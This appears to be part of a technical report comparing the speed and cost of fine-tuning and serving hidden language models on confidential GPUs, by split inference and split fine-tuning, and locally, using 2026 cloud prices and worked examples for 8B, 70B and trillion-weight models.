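*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) measured the speed of split inference over the public internet. An RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, ran the first two and last two layers of Mistral 7B, and a rented A100 ran the other 28. Each token took 120 ms, or 8.3 tokens per second, of which 77 ms was the network, 26 ms the local GPU and 16 ms the A100. The RTX 3090 running the whole model reached about 39 tokens per second, or 26 ms per token, so it took as long to run four layers in the split system as it did to run all 32 on its own. Better software could probably remove much of that local time. A 12-billion-weight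 model was almost as fast, at 8.0 tokens per second, because the network still took most of the time.

Cunningham's main way around the limit is lookahead decoding. The software collects short sequences of tokens from its earlier guesses and sends several guessed tokens along with the next real one. The owner processes them all in one round trip. The customer keeps only the guesses that match what the model would have written, so the text is the same as without guessing when the model always picks its most likely token.

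Guessing ahead produced an average of 1.2 to 1.25 tokens per round trip, which raised the speed only from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second at best. Generating code was 27% faster because code is repetitive, but creative writing didn't speed up because larger messages and extra computing cancelled the benefit. A small open model on the customer's machine could make better guesses. Cunningham cites work from 2023 that used this method to make unsplit models two to three times faster.

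A shorter connection helps more. Cunningham's measurements give these projections for Mistral 7B:

| Round trip | Network limit | One token at a time | With lookahead decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 50 tokens/s | 15.9 | 18.6 |
| 40 ms | 25 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| 80 ms | 12.5 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| 150 ms | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 |

The network route can affect speed more than distance does. Cunningham rented GPUs in Texas from two providers. One sent all traffic through a proxy in Virginia, which raised the round trip to 200–400 ms and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens per second. The other connected directly, with a round trip of 80–100 ms, and reached 11 to 17 tokens per second. Those 11 to 17 came from interactive sessions and are well above what Cunningham's formula predicts for such a link, so 8 to 9 tokens per second is a safer expectation.

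### Serving an open model

A customer who tuned an open model locally has no such limits. They can add the adapter to the original weights once and save the result as an ordinary model, so the adapter doesn't slow it down. They can then compress the model, move it to a cheaper GPU, or run it on a laptop if it is small enough.

Akamai, a cloud company that rents out these GPUs, measured 1.32 times the throughput on an RTX Pro 6000 after compressing a 49-billion-weight open model from eight bits per weight to four. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models* describes a larger saving at Sully.ai, which automates clinical paperwork and cut its serving costs by 90% when it moved from closed models to open ones. Sully.ai also rebuilt its whole serving system, and NVIDIA chose the example, so this is close to a best case.

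An enclave can also merge and compress a model if the owner has approved the program that does it. But the customer can run the result only on machines with confidential mode, and only while the owner keeps releasing the key.

### When serving costs more than training

Suppose a LoRA job on Llama 3.3 70B would take ten hours on eight unprotected B300s. At the 1.42× slowdown that Verma and Drean measured, it takes 14.2 hours, so protection adds 4.2 hours once. The same machine then serves the tuned model at full load. Serving adds more time than training did after

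H = T × (s₁ − 1) ÷ (s₂ − 1)

hours of unprotected serving work, where T is the unprotected training time, s₁ is the training slowdown and s₂ is the serving slowdown.

| Loss when serving | Time added to each 24 hours of work | Exceeds the training overhead after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 minutes | 17 days |
| 3% | 45 minutes | 6 days |
| 15% | 4.2 hours | 1 day |
| 35% | 12.9 hours | 8 hours |

The total loss from serving exceeds the loss from training on the first day with unpatched software, and within weeks even with good software. A customer who plans to use the model for a year should therefore care more about the serving loss. A server with spare capacity is an exception. Yin and Wang measured a loss of only 1.1% when requests arrived slowly enough to leave the server idle some of the time.

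For a split model, the equivalent is the time people spend waiting. The ten-million-token training job described earlier needs about 89 minutes of network time at 1 Gbit/s with a 50 ms round trip. On the same connection, a 500-token reply needs 25 seconds, so about 210 replies use as much network time as the whole training job. The bank that wants only a category for each complaint needs one or two tokens per answer, and a 500-token complaint would need about a fifth of a second of network time.

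## The cost of three fine-tuning jobs by each route

Fine-tuning on a confidential GPU can cost more than on an ordinary one because the job takes longer and the seller may charge more per hour. In split fine-tuning, the customer and the model owner each need GPUs, and both sets may sit idle while data crosses the network. Rental prices vary so much between sellers that the choice of seller can matter more than either effect.

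### Rental prices in 2026

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, offers the same GPU with and without protection. On 7 November 2026, CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*, a page on an independent price tracker, listed the confidential machine, which has one H100, at $6.98 an hour in the East US 2 region. On 2 December, CloudPrice's *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5* listed the ordinary machine at the same price in the same region. Both have 40 virtual processors and 320 GiB of main memory, but the confidential one is slightly less capable because it has no accelerated networking and a lower limit on disk operations (30,000 a second against 100,000).

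Google adds a surcharge instead. On 23 June 2026, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* listed it at $0.98 per H100 per hour on demand, plus small amounts for processors and memory. The H100 surcharge is a tenth of the $9.80 an hour that Google Cloud's price list for managed training, *Agent Platform pricing*, showed for an H100 on 5 September.

Customers cannot rent a confidential H100 from Google on demand. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, it is available only as a spot machine, which Google can take back at any time, or through "flex-start", where the job waits until a machine is free. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* listed one ordinary H100 at $4.79 an hour on flex-start on 2 May 2026. The flex-start surcharge for confidential computing is $0.457 an hour for the GPU, or about $0.51 including 26 processors and 234 GB of memory.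 A confidential H100 therefore costs about $5.30 an hour, or 10.7% more.

Smaller companies charge less. Phala charges $84 for the first 24 hours on a confidential H200, or $3.50 an hour. *Confidential GPU Cloud in 2026*, a post by another seller, lists even lower prices for the H100.

| Price per hour, 2026 | Ordinary | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, one H100 | $6.98 (2 December) | $6.98 (7 November) |
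| Google flex-start, one H100 | $4.79 (2 May) | $5.30 (surcharge of 23 June) |
| Google flex-start, eight H100s | $38.32 (2 May) | $42.42 (surcharge of 23 June) |
| Google flex-start, eight H200s | $42.40 (2 May) | not sold |
| Google flex-start, eight B200s | $64.44 (2 May) | not sold |
| Phala, one H200 | – | $3.50 (undated) |
| *Confidential GPU Cloud in 2026*, one H100 | – | $2.69 (undated) |
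| *Confidential GPU Cloud in 2026*, one H200 | – | $3.60 (undated) |
| *Confidential GPU Cloud in 2026*, one B200 | – | $7.50 (undated) |
| Akamai, one RTX PRO 6000 | $3.00 (12 October) | – |

An ordinary H100 rented for $2.82 an hour in March 2026, according to a market index kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which is more than the $2.69 the small seller charges for a protected one. At Google, eight ordinary H100s cost $38.32 an hour on flex-start and $101.01 through managed training, a 2.6-fold difference, while confidential mode adds about a tenth to the cost.

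The newer B200 may not save money on a protected job. On flex-start it costs about $8.06 per GPU-hour, 1.7 times as much as an H100, so it must train 1.7 times as fast to match the H100's cost. Its slower kernel launches in confidential mode make that harder, especially with short examples.

Split fine-tuning also adds charges for outbound data. Akamai's *Cloud GPU Pricing* listed a rate of $0.005 per gigabyte on 12 October 2026, and the RTX PRO 6000 plans include no free transfer.

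### Combining price and speed

The two effects multiply:

relative cost = (confidential price ÷ ordinary price) ÷ (1 − L)

When GPUs cost the same with and without protection, as on Azure, protection multiplies the cost of a job by 1/(1 − L), where L is the throughput loss. Verma and Drean measured a loss of 18.0% for full fine-tuning of Gemma 4 31B, which multiplies the cost by 1.22, and 32.3% for LoRA, which multiplies it by 1.48. A LoRA job that cost $100 without protection would then cost $148 with it.

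| Confidential price compared with ordinary price | 10% loss | 18% loss | 32.3% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (Azure) | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| 10.7% higher (Google) | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.64 |
| Twice as high | 2.22 | 2.44 | 2.95 |

A 10.7% price premium adds as much to the cost of a job as losing 9.7% of the training speed. The last row is included because *Confidential GPU Cloud in 2026* puts Azure's confidential H100 at $14 an hour, twice the tracker's figure. That post comes from a competitor and lists the Azure GPU with 80 GB of memory, while Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series* gives 94 GB. The tracker's $6.98 looks more reliable, but a customer should check it against Azure's own quote.

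### Finding a confidential GPU

The seller may not have the machine a job needs. CloudPrice lists Azure's confidential H100 in four regions and the ordinary one in 28. Microsoft offers the confidential version in only one size, with one GPU, so a job that needs several GPUs inside one enclave cannot run there.

Google's H100 machines have up to eight GPUs, but confidential ones have extra limits, so a customer should confirm that the eight-GPU size is available before planning around it. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* also rules out reservations for confidential H100s and clusters of confidential GPU machines, so a customer cannot book a start date or spread a large job over two machines.

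Small jobs now have another option. A confidential machine with one RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with 96 GB of memory, became generally available on 7 August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Release notes* (2026). Customers can rent this one on demand or reserve it.

RTTNews' *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026) reports that Google plans to offer confidential computing across a whole rack of GPUs on bare-metal servers, but gives no date. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* cites a system of 72 Blackwell GPUs as an example. Those GPUs have over 20,000 GB of memory in total, so full fine-tuning of a trillion-weight model would fit inside one rack.

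Small sellers now offer bigger protected machines, but they have few of them. The seller behind *Confidential GPU Cloud in 2026* listed four H100s, 36 H200s and ten B200s in stock. That is enough for at most four eight-GPU machines with H200s, one with B200s and none with H100s. Ordinary GPUs were also scarce in spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

### Three example jobs

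The three jobs below all use LoRA. The smallest trains an 8-billion-weight model on one million tokens, about as much text as eight novels. The middle one trains a 70-billion-weight model on ten million tokens. The largest trains a trillion-weight mixture of experts, modelled on Kimi K2 and stored at four bits per weight, on 100 million tokens.

| | 8B model | 70B model | Trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
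| Training tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Machine | One H100 | Eight H100s | Eight H200s |
| Training time without protection | 1.9 minutes | 21 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Data sent in split fine-tuning | 33 GB | 655 GB | 5.7 TB |

The training times come from the same scaled NVIDIA benchmark as the earlier estimates for split fine-tuning. They are close to the best case, particularly for the mixture of experts, which also has to pass tokens between GPUs. Each job also needs half an hour of machine time to start up, load the model and check the result.

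The cost estimates for the confidential route assume that training takes 1.48 times as long, the largest slowdown reported on real eight-GPU machines. Prices are Google's flex-start rates plus the 10.7% premium. Google does not sell confidential H200s, so the estimate for the largest job adds the same premium to the ordinary H200 price.

The cost of split fine-tuning has three parts:

cost = customer's GPU hours × price + owner's GPU hours × price + gigabytes sent × price per gigabyte

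The customer rents one RTX PRO 6000 from Akamai at $3.00 an hour and does a tenth of the arithmetic on it. The estimate assumes this GPU is as fast as an H100, which probably overstates its speed. The two sides cut the model in two places, send two bytes per number over a 1 Gbit/s line and wait 50 milliseconds for each round trip. Every gigabyte sent is outbound traffic for one side or the other, so each one costs $0.005.

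If the owner reserves the machine for one customer, that customer pays for GPU hours over the whole job, including the time the machine spends waiting. If the owner shares it among enough customers to keep it busy, each pays only for its own computing time.

| Route | 8B, 1 million tokens | 70B, 10 million tokens | Trillion weights, 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fine-tuning | 0.53 h, $2.55 | 0.85 h, $33 | 2.1 h, $90 |
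| Confidential GPU | 0.55 h, $2.90 | 1.0 h, $43 | 2.9 h, $135 |
| Split, owner's machine reserved | 0.61 h, $4.90 | 2.6 h, $110 | 16 h, $770 |
| Split, owner's machine shared | 0.61 h, $2.13 | 2.6 h, $23 | 16 h, $139 |

These figures cover hardware and data only. They leave out the owner's profit, licence fees and staff time.

Protection adds 35 cents to the smallest job, about $11 to the middle one and about $46 to the largest. The half-hour of start-up lowers the percentage overhead on the two smaller jobs. The 8B model trains for only two minutes, so protection raises its total bill by 14%, although it raises the cost of the training itself by 64%.

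Split fine-tuning is cheaper than local fine-tuning for the two smaller models if customers share the owner's machine. A shared server already has the model loaded, while a local customer pays for half an hour of an eight-GPU machine before and after a 21-minute job. The saving comes from sharing rather than splitting, and the owner would probably keep part of it as profit. On a reserved machine, the split 70B job costs more than three times as much as local fine-tuning, because eight H100s sit idle for about an hour and a half waiting for data.

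The 70B job is cheaper to run on confidential hardware if the weights are stored at four bits. They then take up 35 GB and fit on Azure's single 94 GB H100. Training on one GPU takes about eight times as long as on eight before the overhead of protection is added, and 4.2 hours with it. Including start-up, the job takes 4.7 hours and costs about $33, which is $10 less than on eight confidential H100s at Google. This estimate ignores the extra work and possible loss of accuracy from four-bit weights.

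Many hosted fine-tuning services charge per million training tokens. In that unit, training rent without start-up comes to:

| Training rent per million tokens | Ordinary | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model | $0.15 | $0.25 |
| 70B model | $1.35 | $2.21 |
| Trillion-weight mixture of experts | $0.68 | $1.12 |

A hosted service's prices should be higher because they also have to cover idle machines, support and profit. The trillion-weight model is cheaper to train per token than the 70B model because it uses fewer than half as many weights for each token, but it needs a machine with far more memory.

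### When the largest models need a rented cluster

Few customers own a machine with eight H200s, so for the largest job the "local" route would usually mean renting one. Kimi K3 is larger still, and its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,400 GB at four bits. That is more than eight H200s can hold, and it nearly fills eight B200s before training begins.

*SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* reports that LMSYS, a group that develops open software for running and training language models, trained LoRA matrices on K3 for 12 hours by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model generates answers and learns from their scores. K3's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. If two machines with eight B200s each are enough for this run, renting them for 12 hours would cost about $1,550 at Google's flex-start price of 2 May 2026.

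A protected version of this job is harder to arrange. Google's confidential GPU machines cannot form clusters, and Azure's have one GPU each. A single machine with eight B300s has 2,304 GB of GPU memory and could hold K3 at four bits. Verma and Drean ran their Blackwell tests on such a machine in confidential mode. Full fine-tuning would still need many machines, or one of the planned racks.

### Repeated runs

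Fine-tuning rarely works on the first attempt, so customers change the learning rate, clean the data and try again. The next table assumes twenty consecutive runs on the same rental, so the customer pays for start-up once.

| Hardware and data for twenty runs | 8B model | 70B model | Trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fine-tuning | $5.50 | $289 | $1,390 |
| Confidential GPU | $7.70 | $463 | $2,260 |
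| Split, owner's machine reserved | $24 | $1,810 | $14,960 |
| Split, owner's machine shared | $14 | $436 | $2,750 |

Confidential runs of the two larger models now cost 1.60 and 1.63 times as much as local ones, close to the formula's 1.64, because start-up no longer hides much of the overhead. Start-up no longer hides the cost of splitting either, so a shared machine costs more than local fine-tuning for all three models. The twenty split runs of the largest model would take 13 days.

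The customer can shorten those runs by freezing its first layers and sending their activations only once for all twenty. If it also uses eight-bit numbers, the largest job would send 1.4 TB per run instead of 5.7 TB, and twenty runs on a reserved machine would cost about $5,900.

Confidential GPUs from a small seller could remove the cost gap. Twenty protected runs of the largest model take about 48 hours. At Phala's price of $3.50 per GPU-hour, eight H200s for that time cost about $1,350, slightly less than the unprotected runs at Google's price. A customer could probably find cheaper ordinary GPUs too, so this comparison reflects how widely prices vary more than the cost of protection.

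### Slower networks and higher prices

Connection speed has a large effect on split fine-tuning and almost none on the other two routes. The table shows one run with the owner's machine reserved.

| Connection | 70B model | Trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 15.7 h, $652 | 131 h, $5,980 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.6 h, $110 | 16 h, $770 |
| 10 Gbit/s | 1.3 h, $56 | 4.9 h, $249 |

At 100 Mbit/s the largest job would keep eight H200s waiting for most of a week, so owners are unlikely to reserve a machine for it. A customer can avoid a slow office line by renting its GPU in a data centre. Akamai's RTX PRO 6000 plans offer 40 Gbit/s in and 16 Gbit/s out, although what matters is the speed between Akamai and the model's owner. The customer then has to trust Akamai with its text, or find a seller that offers the same GPU in confidential mode.

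At Akamai's rate, data charges are only $3.28 for the 70B job and $29 for the largest. At ten cents per gigabyte, twenty times Akamai's rate, they would be $66 and $573. A reserved machine would still cost more than the data transfer in both jobs, but on a shared machine the data charge would be the largest expense.

The cost of the confidential route depends on the price premium and the slowdown. With no premium, the 70B job would cost $39 instead of $43. If confidential GPUs cost twice as much as ordinary ones, the job would cost $78. If training ran at a fifth of the benchmark speed, as it might with short examples, the local job would cost $87 and the confidential one $132.

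The worst published slowdown is the 41.6× that Lee and colleagues found in their emulation. At that rate, the 70B job would take 15 hours and cost $643. At their 3.03× after tuning, it would cost $67. Slowdowns on real hardware have been far smaller than 41.6×. A customer can measure the slowdown cheaply by running the first hundred steps on an open model of the same size with confidential mode on and off.

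### What the customer is choosing between

All the comparisons so far measure the overhead by comparing the same model with and without protection. But a customer cannot run a hidden model unprotected, because that would reveal the weights. The nearest real alternative for the same model is to send the training data to the owner, who fine-tunes the model on ordinary GPUs. The overhead is therefore roughly what the customer pays to keep its data from the owner.

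More often the customer will be deciding between a hidden model and a different, open one. That comparison includes the owner's fee and the quality of the two models:

extra cost of the hidden model = owner's fee + protected GPU cost − ordinary GPU cost of the open model

This is worth paying if the better results are worth more to the customer. Suppose a bank sorts 100,000 complaints a year, and each mistake costs $5 in staff time to correct. If the hidden model gets 94% right and the best open model the bank can run gets 92%, the hidden model saves 2,000 corrections, or $10,000, a year. For a 70B model, twenty protected training runs cost only $174 more than twenty unprotected ones, so the bank saves money if the owner charges less than about $10,000 a year.

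The open model can easily be the better choice. If both models get 94% right, the hidden one saves nothing to offset even a small fee. A customer can compare the two before paying for protection, since most owners let people try a model through an online service.

The customer's hardware also limits its choice of open models. On 2 December 2026, the highest-ranked open model that CloudPrice listed as fitting on one 94 GB H100 at 16 bits per weight was Qwen3.8 27B, in 55th place. The best open models need a machine with eight GPUs or more. A hidden model that fits on one GPU could therefore save the customer from renting a larger machine, which matters more than a 1.48× slowdown. The customer can only find out whether such a model exists for a given job by testing.

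Confidential mode adds far more to the cost of serving a busy model than to the cost of training it. One H100 running all year at Azure's $6.98 an hour costs about $61,000. If it is fully loaded and confidential mode slows it by 15%, the customer needs about $10,800 of extra GPU time a year. A bank with 100,000 complaints would use only a few hours of GPU time a year, so the same slowdown would add very little to its bill. CPU enclaves, an option for light traffic, can also be more cost-effective than confidential GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*.

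### Why small customers may still stay away

The extra rent alone looks too small to influence anyone's decision. Ten hours of an engineer's time preparing training data, at $100 an hour, costs more than twice as much as twenty protected runs of the 70B model. Prices differ between sellers by more than the premium for protection, and the owner's fee may be larger than both.

The argument is weaker for small customers, whose costs mostly do not shrink with the job. Phala, for example, has a 24-hour minimum charge of $84. The 8B job trains for about three minutes in confidential mode, so the customer pays 33 times the $2.55 that the local job costs. The minimum applies again after every stop and restart, so five attempts on five separate days would cost $420. Leaving the machine running between attempts would be cheaper only if the attempts were close together.

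Azure's listed price is hourly with no such minimum, so the protected 8B job would cost $3.82 there and the unprotected one $3.72. But Azure has few regions, and a firm whose data must stay in a particular country may find no confidential GPU there. *Confidential GPU Cloud in 2026*, published by a seller, also reports that customers need manual approval.

Setting up the job also takes staff time, because the customer has to check attestation, agree on a training program with the owner and get the key released. Verma and Drean point out that existing programs often have to be changed to perform well in confidential mode, contrary to the promise that they will run as they are. Two days of an engineer's time at $100 an hour cost $1,600, which is more than 500 times the rent for one 8B job.

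Debugging is also harder because the GPU's performance counters are unavailable and the customer cannot inspect the hidden model to see which layer is causing a problem. A programmer could first debug the same training code on an open model with protection off, then move to the enclave once the code works. This costs little on an ordinary H100 at $4.79 an hour, but it won't reveal problems that occur only in confidential mode.

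The owner also has fixed costs. If it spends $50,000 building and reviewing a training program that it trusts with its weights, it must recover $5,000 from each of ten customers, but only $50 from each of a thousand. Protected fine-tuning is therefore likely to reach small customers through a service that spreads these costs over many of them. Phala's $84 minimum suggests that even bare GPU rental does not yet spread its costs this way.
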